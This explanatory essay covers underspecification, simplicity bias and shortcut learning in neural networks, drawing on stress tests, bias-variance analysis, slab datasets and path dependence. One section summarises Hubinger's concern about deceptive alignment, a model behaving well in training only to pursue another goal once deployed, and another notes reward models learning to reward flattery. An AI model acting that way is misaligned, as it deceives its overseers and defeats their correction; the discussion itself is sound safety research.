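# Models that fit the data equally well: failures that vary with the random seed and shortcuts that every run learns

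## Two ways equally accurate models can go wrong

Machine learning produces a model, today usually a neural network, by adjusting many numbers called weights until the model's outputs match the answers in a set of examples. Engineers then test the model on examples they kept back, but this test covers only the kinds of input found in the training examples. Models with very different weights can pass the test with about the same score and may behave quite differently once the inputs change. They may also all make the same mistake, which is harder to notice.

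Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish photographs of camels from photographs of polar bears. The camels in the training photographs are tan, have humps and stand on sand. The bears are white, have no humps and stand on snow. A model could sort these pictures by the animal's shape, its colour or the background, and each rule would label every picture correctly. Each rule also works on held-out data, meaning examples that come from the same source as the training set (the *training distribution*) but are not used in training. Models that score about the same on held-out data are *equal-fit models*.

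The rules give different answers for a photograph of a polar bear in a sandy zoo enclosure. Shape and colour give "bear", while background gives "camel". This photograph is *off-distribution*, meaning that it differs in kind from the ones in training. The background is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but that the designers did not intend the model to use. Colour is also a shortcut, but showing that would take a different photograph, such as one of a muddy bear. A collection of such pictures makes a *stress test*, an evaluation on inputs chosen to reveal which features a model relies on. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used one such collection, in which each picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another.

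People know that "camel" refers to the animal, so they know that shape is the right choice, but the photographs don't contain that information. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that preferring colour over shape would be sensible for reading traffic signs. They use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to do the task as people want it done.

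We could train the classifier ten times. Each time through the training procedure, from starting weights to finished model, is a *training run*. A number called the *random seed* fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Six runs might produce models that rely on shape, and four might produce models that rely on background. The mistake about the bear on sand is then a *run-specific failure*, which occurs in some runs but not others. If all ten models rely on background, the same mistake is a *shared failure*.

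### Structural conflict and underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, start from the common explanation that models fail off-distribution because the training data and the intended use conflict structurally. In their dermatology example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have rested on things the photograph does not show, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on held-out data. In deployment, however, there would be no ink. On this view, every competent run should learn such a useful feature, so two identically trained models should show the same defects.

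Their own explanation for many failures is different. Write the expected error of a model $f$ on the training distribution $P$ as

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ scores the gap between the model's answer and the true one. There may be a whole set of models for which this number is about as low as it can get. If they behave differently off-distribution, the training procedure suffers from *underspecification*: it could return any of them, and the held-out score gives no reason to return a good one. Identically trained models should then diverge on stress tests, and D'Amour and colleagues found that they did when they retrained large networks with little changed beyond the seed.

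The simplest demonstration by D'Amour and colleagues uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. In this model, $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. In the early weeks almost everybody is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Data from those weeks can therefore determine only this difference, not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 a day, so both fit the early curve. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the two parameters by gradient descent, which reduces error in small steps and is also used to train neural networks, their forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

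The same example shows a case that their contrast leaves out. Gradient descent on fixed data involves no chance, so analysts who all started from the same $\beta$ and $D$ would get the same forecast. If that starting point was a poor one, they would all be wrong. The task would still be just as underspecified, because the forecasts would agree only as a result of the shared starting point.

An *inductive bias* is anything in the architecture, the optimiser or the starting weights that makes training prefer one solution over another that fits the data equally well. When the task is underspecified, a strong enough inductive bias leads separate runs to share the same failures. For neural networks the obvious candidate is *simplicity bias*, the tendency to use the simplest predictive feature and ignore harder ones. Sand and snow fill most of the picture and are probably easier to tell apart than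 humps, so all ten runs might settle on the background even though shape fits the data just as well.

D'Amour and colleagues call their retraining protocol a "conservative indicator" because it explores only some of the models that fit equally well. Teney and colleagues add that different starting weights do not always produce significantly different models, so their own training procedure explicitly penalizes similarity between models. Runs that match on held-out data but differ systematically on a stress test therefore show that the task is underspecified, but finding the same shortcut in every run does not settle whether it is.

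The two explanations call for different fixes. If the cause is structural conflict, a model that uses only the intended feature must score lower on held-out data, so the options are to change the data or accept the lower score. If the cause is an inductive bias, there is a model that uses the intended feature and scores just as well, and the problem is getting training to find it.

### The part of the error that other runs reveal

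An old formula in statistics, the bias-variance decomposition, puts the two patterns side by side. Fix one input. Let $y$ be the true answer, $f_r$ the output of training run $r$, and $\bar f$ the mean output over all the runs that the procedure could produce. The error of one run is

$$f_r - y = (f_r - \bar f) + (\bar f - y).$$

Square this and average over runs. The cross term is $2(\bar f - y)$ times the average of $f_r - \bar f$, and that average is zero because $\bar f$ is the mean. What remains is

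$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[(f_r - y)^2\big] = (\bar f - y)^2 + \mathbb{E}_r\big[(f_r - \bar f)^2\big].$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which reflects error that all runs share, and the second is the variance, which reflects scatter from run to run. "Bias" here has its statistical meaning of a consistent error. An inductive bias may cause such an error, but it may also be what makes a model right.

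An *ensemble* is several models for the same task whose outputs someone averages or compares. Take averaging first. The average of $M$ independent runs still has mean $\bar f$, while its variance is smaller by a factor of $M$, so its expected squared error is

$$(\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(f_r - \bar f)^2\big].$$

Averaging over more runs does not reduce the bias. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found the same pattern in a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, on difficult science questions. They averaged up to 32 repeated answers from the same model. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change.

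Comparing runs, like averaging them, deals only with the variance. The expected squared difference between two independent runs is exactly twice the variance and does not depend on the label $y$, so the variance can be estimated on unlabelled inputs. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, estimate the variance by comparing models, but they need the true labels to get the bias, which they calculate by subtracting the variance from the measured error.

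Their measurements suggest that bias, the term that needs labels, can be the larger one. They trained image classifiers on separate halves of a set of 50,000 small photographs and tested them on pictures with added noise, blur and weather effects. Both terms rose, and most of the extra error was bias. This doesn't show that the models learned shortcuts, because squared bias covers every error that the average of the runs makes, including errors on pictures too degraded for any of the models to classify.

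The same limit applies to the standard *deep ensemble*, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a way to tell when a network's answers deserve little trust. The method trains several networks from different starting weights, using a scoring rule that gives accurate probabilities the best expected score, and then averages the probabilities they predict. An average spread over several answers is a warning, and the spread comes partly from disagreement between the networks and partly from each network's own uncertainty. They reported that the ensembles expressed higher uncertainty on inputs from unfamiliar distributions, which is a real benefit. But the ensemble gives no warning when every network is confident for the same bad reason.

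### Eleven models and a hundred questions

Yes/no answers need separate treatment because they are combined by majority vote, not by averaging. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) splits many kinds of error exactly into parts that add up to the total. No such split is available for a plain count of right and wrong answers, where the effect of diversity depends on the labels.

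Eleven models answer the same 100 yes/no questions, and each gets 30 wrong. To compare two of them, one can take their *disagreement*, the share of questions on which they give different answers. One can also take their *error consistency*, which is how far they are right and wrong on the same questions beyond what their accuracies imply by chance. Geirhos and colleagues measure it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. If the two models have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, and their successes and failures are unrelated, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong should be

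$$c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

With $c_{obs}$ for the share actually observed,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the models' errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions. Here every model has accuracy 0.7, so $c_{exp} = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58$ regardless of which questions each model gets wrong.

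Suppose first that the models' errors are independent. Two models differ when one is right and the other wrong, which happens on $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$ of the questions. They match on the remaining 0.58, and kappa is 0. The vote is wrong only when at least six of the eleven models are wrong. With each model wrong 30% of the time, the probability of this is about 8%.

Suppose instead that all eleven models miss the same 30 questions. They never disagree, so kappa is 1, and their vote is wrong on 30% of the questions, the same error rate as each model alone.

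Real ensembles probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose every model gets the same 20 of 100 questions wrong, and each model errs independently with probability 1/8 on each of the other 80, which adds 10 errors per model on average. Two models can differ only on those 80. They differ on each with probability $2 \times \frac{1}{8} \times \frac{7}{8}$, or about 0.22, so their disagreement rate over the whole set is 0.175. That makes $c_{obs}$ 0.825 and kappa $0.245/0.42$, or about 0.58. The vote corrects nearly all the independent errors but none of the 20 shared ones, so it is wrong on about 20% of the questions.

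| How the errors fall | Disagreement | Kappa | Squared bias | Variance | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.42 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 8% |
| Identical | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 30% |
| Twenty in common, the rest scattered | 0.175 | 0.58 | 0.2125 | 0.0875 | 20% |

Scoring "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 makes a single model's error rate equal to its squared error, which again splits into squared bias and variance. In each row, these two add up to the model's 30% error, and the disagreement is twice the variance. The vote's error does not split this way, because the vote rounds the average to a yes or a no. Rounding usually reduces error but can increase it. For example, on a question where each model has a 60% chance of error, a vote of eleven models is wrong about 75% of the time.

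Voting in the mixed ensemble leaves two thirds of a typical model's errors uncorrected, because on those questions every model gives the same wrong answer. An engineer would still have some reason to feel reassured, since the models visibly disagree on other questions and the vote is more accurate than any single model.

If the models made identical errors, an engineer without an answer key would see them agree on all hundred answers. Eleven faultless models would also agree on all hundred. The engineer cannot use kappa to tell these cases apart, because computing it requires knowing which answers are right, and for faultless models the formula gives zero divided by zero. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend measuring kappa only where accuracy is neither perfect nor at the level of guessing.

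Even a high kappa does not prove that two models share a strategy. Geirhos and colleagues argue that matching errors are necessary but not sufficient for this, just as two sorting programs can reach the same output by different steps. For example, a model that relies on colour and a model that relies on background will both mistake a muddy bear on sand for a camel. On a stress test made up of such pictures, their errors would match perfectly even though they had learned different shortcuts.

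### What counts as the same training

The runs in these examples differ only in their seed. Researchers also vary other things, and whether a failure counts as shared or run-specific depends on what they vary.

The training data are one such thing. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, split the variance again, with $S$ for the sample of training data and $O$ for the random choices of the optimiser, which in practice means the seed:

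$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_O(f \mid S)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_O[f \mid S]\big).$$

The first term measures how much results vary when networks are retrained on one dataset with new seeds, averaged over datasets. The second measures how much results would vary with a fresh sample of data, after averaging over seeds. They estimated both by training 100 networks at each of several widths. Once the networks had more than enough capacity for the data, the seed term shrank as they grew wider, while the data term levelled off and made up most of the total. These networks were small, with a single hidden layer, so the proportions may not hold for modern networks. Still, in any study that keeps one dataset and changes only the seed, every error caused by chance features of that dataset will look like a shared failure.

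*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared a standard image classifier with others that differed from it progressively more: in starting weights, then training settings, architecture, training objective and finally dataset. All the models had accuracies between 74% and 78%, to keep the comparison fair. At each step, the share of pictures that only one model of a pair got right grew. Combining the standard classifier, which scored 76.5%, with a model trained in a different way on very different data, which scored 75.5%, raised accuracy to 83.4%. Some of the mistakes that classifiers differing only in their seed would share therefore come from the way they were all built and trained, and other image classifiers can avoid them.

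Developers of language models first *pretrain* a model on a very large body of text and then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of examples for some purpose. Many studies fine-tune one pretrained model repeatedly, so a quirk of that single pretraining run can appear in every fine-tuned copy and be mistaken for something every pretraining run would produce. This is a practical concern because D'Amour and colleagues found that reliance on particular shortcuts varied with the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed.

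Hägele and colleagues vary the least, sampling answers repeatedly from one trained model to test whether AI failures look like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal (bias) or like inconsistency (variance). A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample counts as biased on their measure, even though training with a different seed might have produced a model without the fault. They conclude that variance makes up a growing share of the error as models reason for longer. This finding concerns repeated samples from the same model, and it does not show that separately trained models would fail in different ways.

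Their headline number, variance as a fraction of total error, has also drawn an objection. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that when a model's most common answer is correct, this method counts all of its error on that question as variance, even if the model is rarely wrong. The trend with model size also depends on the measure. In two model families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the fraction is higher for the largest model than for the smallest, while four alternative measures fall from smallest to largest in every family tested. The squared-error split has a milder version of the same problem. If a model gets a yes/no question wrong one time in ten, variance makes up nine tenths of its error. It seems wiser to look at bias and variance separately than at variance as a fraction of the total.

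### Judgments that nobody has made

Someone can resolve the uncertainty about camels and bears by photographing a bear on sand, labeling the picture and testing the models on it. No such test is available for *value extrapolation*, which means extending human value judgments from familiar options to options unlike any that people have judged. Developers already do something like this on a modest scale when they train a *reward model* on people's preferences between outputs. The reward model scores new outputs, and developers use those scores to train another model.

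The judgments available for training cover options that people have encountered, and quite different rules may fit those judgments equally well. An outcome that people rate highly often leaves them better off, is one they would approve of if asked, and resembles what they are used to. These properties mostly occur together in ordinary life, as humps and sand do in photos of camels. An option that no one has encountered could have some of these properties without the others, and there would be no label for it.

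The squared bias contains the true answer $y$, and Hägele and colleagues note that bias is defined only relative to a target. They also separate the bias that comes from missing the training objective from the bias that comes from training on an objective that was not the intended one. The second kind is a concern when models learn values, because it creates a structural conflict like the one in the example of ink on the skin. If the people who gave the judgments tended to reward flattery, a model that fits those judgments well will reward it too, whatever its seed.

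Developers can still measure disagreement between runs. If two reward models rank a strange option differently, at least one is wrong, and a developer who sees this can stop and ask people. But if every run has learned the same proxy for what people value, the runs will agree, just as they would if they had all learned the right thing. How often training pushes all runs towards one proxy depends on its inductive biases, which researchers can study directly in tasks where they write the labels themselves.

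## Artificial data in which the simplicity of each feature is controlled

In the camel example, it was only a guess that sand is easier to recognise than humps. Nobody can tell from a photograph how hard each feature is for a network to learn, so it is difficult to separate a preference for simple features from a preference for, say, large or colourful ones. With artificial data, researchers can design several features that each predict the label perfectly, give each one a known difficulty, and see which ones the trained networks use.

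### Features made of slabs

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses datasets in which each example is a list of numbers, usually 50, with a label of +1 or −1. Each number is one feature. In a *linear* feature, the positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and the negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a *k-slab* feature, the two classes occupy $k$ alternating stretches of the number line. With three slabs, the negatives lie in the middle and the positives on both sides, so separating them takes two cuts. A 5-slab feature takes four cuts and a 7-slab feature takes six.

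One feature is simpler than another if a classifier needs fewer linear pieces to get the best possible accuracy from it alone. This definition doesn't depend on what networks find easy, so it doesn't guarantee that networks will prefer the simplest feature.

One dataset combined a linear feature with forty-nine 5-slab features, and another combined a 5-slab feature with forty-nine 7-slab features. In both, every feature predicted the label perfectly. Before training, Shah and colleagues rotated the data at random, so that no single input to the network corresponded to a single feature.

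To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues scrambled some of them in the test data. They replaced a feature's value in each example with one drawn at random from the whole dataset, so the feature kept its usual range of values but no longer carried any information about the label. Scrambling a feature lowers a network's accuracy to 50% if the network relies on that feature alone, and has no effect if the network ignores it. They also compared the raw scores behind the networks' answers, which is a stricter test because a network could give the same answers with less confidence.

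### One feature used and 249 ignored

Shah and colleagues found that scrambling the simplest feature reduced the accuracy of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance. Scrambling all the harder features at once did not change the networks' answers and barely changed their scores. In one test, they gave a network with 2,000 hidden units one linear feature and 249 harder ones, and it still used only the linear feature.

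The networks could learn the harder features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the harder ones.

They repeated the experiment with pictures, placing a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every picture in one class combined a zero with a car, and every picture in the other combined a one with a truck. Four standard image architectures all relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. The slab data give a cleaner comparison, because the two features in these pictures were not quite equal. One of the four architectures, GoogLeNet, reached only 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell the vehicles apart without the digits.

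The unchanged scores suggest that a network may not become less confident when its evidence conflicts. If it ignores 49 harder features and uses only a simple one, it will be just as confident when the 49 point the other way as when they agree. Shah and colleagues note that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs from a model's outputs may fail for this reason.

They also proved a version of the result for a small network. Each example has a linear feature $x_1 = y$ and a 3-slab feature $x_2$, which is 0 when $y = -1$ and is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance when $y = +1$. The other $d-2$ inputs are noise. The network has one layer of $h$ hidden units:

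$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{h} v_j \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{ij}x_i\Big).$$

Each $v_j$ is fixed at $+1/\sqrt{h}$ or $-1/\sqrt{h}$, and training adjusts only the weights $w_{ij}$. The loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Shah and colleagues show that, with high probability, a few steps of training bring the weights on the linear feature close to $2/\sqrt{h}$ in size. The weights on the slab feature are then smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$ and have hardly changed from their random starting values.

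The first step of training shows where the gap comes from. Gradient descent changes $w_{ij}$ in proportion to $v_j$ times the average of $y x_i$ over all the examples, with those that do not activate unit $j$ counted as zero. For the linear feature, $y x_1 = y^2 = 1$, so every example that activates the unit moves the weight in the same direction. For the slab feature, $y x_2$ is 0 on negative examples and is $+1$ as often as $-1$ on positive ones, so the contributions nearly cancel. Once the linear weights have grown to about $2/\sqrt{h}$, each of the roughly $h/2$ units that respond to a positive example adds $(1/\sqrt{h})(2/\sqrt{h}) = 2/h$ to the output, for a total of about 1. The loss is then almost zero, and so is the gradient on the slab weights.

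This small network doesn't use the harder feature because it learns that feature more slowly. A classifier that used both features would separate the classes by a wider margin and be harder to fool with small changes to the input, but training stops before the network learns to do this.

The preference for simple features can lower accuracy on held-out data. In another dataset, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature by placing a fraction $p$ of the examples in the gap around zero, regardless of label. A classifier that uses only this feature can only guess on those examples, so its accuracy is at most $1 - p/2$. With $p = 0.1$ that is 95%, while a classifier that uses any one of the 7-slab features can reach 100%. For each of six network sizes, they tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. All six networks relied on the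 noisy feature and scored about 95%.

This case is neither structural conflict, because a model without the shortcut would do better on held-out data, nor underspecification, because the competing solutions do not fit equally well. An engineer could detect the problem from the test score, which isn't possible when the simple feature is noiseless, but an ordinary search over training settings did not fix it.

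### When an ensemble gains 20 points and when it gains nothing

Changing the available features let Shah and colleagues produce both failures that vary with the random seed and shortcuts that every run learns. They trained several fully connected networks independently and combined their outputs.

In the first dataset, every feature had 5 slabs, so all were equally simple. Different runs relied on different slabs because they started from different random weights. The researchers kept the training set small so that the networks would overfit. A single network got about 75% of the test examples right, while ensembles of 5 and 10 networks got roughly 90% and 95%.

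The second dataset had one linear feature with 50% noise and many noiseless 7-slab features. Every run learned the linear feature. A single network again scored 75%. Ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks also scored 75%, because all the networks misclassified the same examples.

A single network scores about the same on both datasets, but the errors have different causes. In the first, each network had overfitted to its own slabs, and most of that error was variance, which averaging removes. In the second, 75% is the highest accuracy a network can reach using only the noisy feature, since $1 - 0.5/2 = 0.75$.

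These errors occurred on ordinary test data, but the features the networks used also determine how they would fail off-distribution. If one slab feature in the first dataset stopped predicting the label after deployment, only the runs that relied on that slab would do worse, so the networks would disagree. If the linear feature in the second dataset stopped predicting the label, every run would fail.

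In these experiments, the random seed determines which feature a network learns when features tie for simplest, but every run learns the same feature if one is clearly simplest. Even the difference between a 5-slab feature, which takes four cuts, and a 7-slab feature, which takes six, was enough for networks to ignore the 7-slab features completely. Shah and colleagues did not test smaller differences, such as two features that need the same number of cuts but leave slightly different amounts of room between the classes, so it is unclear how similar in simplicity features must be before the seed matters.

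The paper suggests, based on this result, that ensembles help in practice because they combine several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, and not because some members learn harder ones like shape. That is plausible for ensembles whose members differ only in their seed, but other methods add a penalty that makes the members differ more.

### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

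Slabs are very unlike photographs. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran a similar experiment with simple pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts or triangles on a black background. The pictures had four features, which they called "cues": colour, scale, shape and orientation. In the training set the cues always varied together, so any one of them was enough to label every picture correctly. For example, all the pictures with the first label might show small red squares at one angle, while those with the second label show medium-sized blue ellipses at another.

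The test set contained every combination of cues, such as a small blue ellipse. Suppose there are $K$ cues with $L$ possible values each, and let $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ be a picture in which the first cue has value $i_1$, the second has value $i_2$ and so on. The accuracy of a network $f$ with respect to cue $k$ is

$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K} \Pr\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k\big].$$

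Four cues with three values each give 81 combinations. Any two cues, such as colour and shape, correspond to the same label in a third of these combinations. A network that follows colour alone therefore scores 100% when colour defines the right answer and about 33% when shape does, and no network can score 100% on two cues at once.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network called ResNet20, and a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another. They trained each one ten times from different starting weights. All three networks relied on colour far more than on any other cue. The feed-forward network and the transformer used it almost exclusively, while ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers excluded colour from the competing cues, scale became dominant.

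In the same experiment with photographs of faces, networks could predict the label from a person's ethnicity, gender or age, and they tended to rely most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But reliance on these features did not explain why the networks labelled the training distribution so accurately. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks had found another cue that nobody had labelled. A stress test can only reveal reliance on features that someone thought to vary, and real photographs may contain other predictive features.

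### Simple solutions may fill more of parameter space

The slab proof attributes the preference to speed, whereas Scimeca and colleagues attribute it to how many settings of the network's weights produce each behaviour. Each possible setting is a point in *parameter space*, which has as many dimensions as the network has weights. Many different points produce the same behaviour. If far more points make the network rely on colour than on orientation, a search that starts at random will probably end at a point that relies on colour.

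The argument for why simple behaviour should be more abundant comes from the theory of *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. Let $p(f)$ be the probability that randomly chosen weights give the function $f$, and let $K(f)$ be the complexity of that function. Earlier work on neural networks, which Scimeca and colleagues build on, supports the bound

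$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a > 0$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. If $a$ were 1, each extra bit of complexity would halve the ceiling on a function's probability, and ten extra bits would lower it about a thousandfold. The bound only limits how common a complex function can be. It doesn't guarantee that every simple function is common.

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so Scimeca and colleagues instead looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could memorise the labels for each cue with less than 1% training error. This took about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. Even their largest network, with about 273,000 parameters, could not memorise the labels for orientation. The networks preferred the cues in the same order, from colour to orientation.

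The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure of simplicity itself relies on a neural network. It shows that networks tend to choose cues that a small ResNet can fit, but not that they prefer whatever has the shortest description. The slab experiments avoid this problem, since anyone can count cuts without training a network, but they concern a much narrower kind of feature.

To look at abundance more directly, Scimeca and colleagues took ResNet20s that each followed one cue, moved their weights varying distances in a random direction, and retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after a large move, while those that had followed another cue gradually switched to colour as the move grew. A network could be moved farthest and still return to its original cue if that cue was colour, followed by shape, scale and orientation.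 This matches the order of preference except that shape and scale are swapped.

Distance is only a rough guide to abundance in a space this large. Increasing the radius of a ball in 200,000 dimensions by 1% multiplies its volume by more than $10^{800}$. The regions that lead to each cue are surely not balls, so the figure is only illustrative, but small differences in distance could correspond to enormous differences in volume.

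They also found curved paths through parameter space that connected a network following colour to one following orientation, with almost no training error anywhere along the way, so the training data left the choice of feature underspecified. Most networks on such a path followed colour, and the switch to orientation came abruptly near the orientation end.

### What a million training runs have in common

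If training finds some functions more often because more settings of the weights produce them, then gradient descent should find each function about as often as a random draw of weights would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard form, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

Imagine drawing weights at random again and again, and keeping only the networks that happen to label the training set $S$ perfectly. Among those, the share that compute a given function $f$ is

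$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(f)$ is the chance that random weights give $f$, and $P(S)$ is the chance that they give any function that fits the training set. Nobody could carry out this procedure directly, because almost every draw would fail. Mingard and colleagues estimated the result with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks come to resemble as they get wider. They compared it with $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$, the share of actual training runs that end at $f$.

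In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a fully connected network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which leaves about $10^{30}$ possible functions. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the training runs. The same functions dominated the random draws, and a function's probability under training was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under random draws. Mingard and colleagues saw similar agreement with other optimisers, architectures and datasets, and conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training begins.

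An idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, missed functions that together made up about a third of the probability under ordinary SGD. The details of the optimiser therefore have some influence, even if it is secondary.

The result does not show that training picks one solution. A few tens of functions is a tiny share of $10^{30}$, but 90% of runs were spread over them and the other 10% over many others. The average network got about two of the 100 images wrong. Some images were much more likely to be misclassified than others, so the runs had weak spots in common, but they did not all make the same mistakes. To a first approximation, an error on one image did not make an error on another more likely.

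A more serious limitation for the question of shortcuts is that Mingard and colleagues took their test images from the same source as their training images. In the training distribution of Scimeca and colleagues, the cues always vary together, so a network that follows colour and a network that follows shape would give identical labels on held-out pictures from that distribution. Mingard and colleagues' definition would count the two networks as the same function. Their experiment therefore shows that trained networks label familiar inputs fairly consistently, but not whether they consistently use the same feature.

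### High and low path dependence

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2022), uses a choice between colour and shape to introduce his concern about a model that behaves well during training only in order to be deployed and then pursue some other goal. During training, this model would behave the same as one that really had the intended goal. Which one a developer gets would depend on inductive biases, as it does with coloured shapes, where he says training consistently finds the colour detector.

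Hubinger considers two ways that inductive biases might work. With *high path dependence*, separate runs can end at very different models, depending on what each learns along the way. With *low path dependence*, similar training procedures converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early on. He leans slightly towards the second, but says both are plausible and allows for a range of cases in between.

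He cites, as evidence for high path dependence, language models that behave differently after fine-tuning on the same data, and game-playing agents whose success varies from run to run. He leans towards low path dependence, partly because of work by Mingard and colleagues. That work is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because they compared networks only on familiar ones. Another of his reasons is *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns the general rule. It looks as if training was bound to reach that rule eventually.

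The term "path dependence" confuses the debate because it covers more than one kind of sensitivity. The LessWrong post *path dependence in ml inductive biases* defines it as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of the training process. Those details include the random seed, the optimiser and any starting weights that someone has chosen on purpose. A procedure might give the same result with every seed but a different result when an engineer changes one of its parts. It is clearer to ask separately whether the choice of feature is repeatable across seeds, whether it is robust to changes in the procedure, and whether it is the choice that people intended.

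The artificial data are fairly strong evidence that repeated runs learn the same feature when one feature is clearly the simplest. But the samples are small. Even if all ten runs of a procedure rely on colour, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Frequent exceptions are less likely because three architectures showed the same preference, but a rare run could still learn a different feature. That could matter a great deal if the run produced a model that millions of people used.

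### Changing the procedure

Shah and colleagues tried to remove the preference for simple features by changing one part of the training procedure at a time. They trained small fully connected networks on data with a linear feature and many 7-slab features.

| What they changed | Features the networks used |
|---|---|
| Optimiser (SGD, Adam or RMSProp) | Linear only |
| Activation function (ReLU, leaky ReLU, PReLU or tanh) | Linear only |
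| Dropout and weight penalties, which discourage overfitting | Linear only |
| Random starting weights, from 10 times smaller to 10 times larger | Linear only |
| Starting weights taken from a network that already used slabs | Linear and slabs |

The last row is the exception. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on slab features alone until it classified the data perfectly. They then replaced a slab that the network did not use with a linear feature and continued training. The network kept using slabs but also came to rely on the linear feature, which it did not need for the task. They suggest that a little remaining training loss may have caused the change. When they instead started from a mix of the slab-trained weights and random weights, with the random weights making up at least half, the network again learned to rely on the linear feature alone.

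The starting weights can therefore affect the outcome. A network that has already learned a hard feature does not simply forget it, which is evidence for high path dependence. But the starting weights have to be far from random to make any difference, and even then the network comes to rely more on the simple feature. No ordinary random seed would produce a network that already classifies slabs perfectly. This row of the table is relevant, though, when a developer starts from a model that someone else has trained, because those weights are far from random.

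Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the choice in a different way, by redesigning the *activation function* that each unit in a network applies to the sum of its inputs. The most common one, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Teney and colleagues instead used a line through about 50 points, which they adjusted automatically. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve the trained network's accuracy on validation data. Each round of training began with new random weights, so the function could not be tailored to one set of starting weights.

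Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten classes. Both parts of each training picture predicted the label. A network with ReLU used only the digits, and when only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. They then designed two activation functions, one using validation pictures in which only the digit was informative and the other using pictures in which only the photograph was. With the same training data, the first function steered networks towards the digits and the second towards the photographs.

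Switching among four standard activation functions made no difference in Shah and colleagues' experiments, while the designed functions made a large difference in theirs. The standard functions are all fairly smooth and never decrease as their input grows. The designed ones can be jagged and can rise and fall repeatedly, which makes it easier for a network to represent abrupt changes. The datasets also differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the preference for simple features is robust across the procedures engineers normally use and less so across the wider range they could use.

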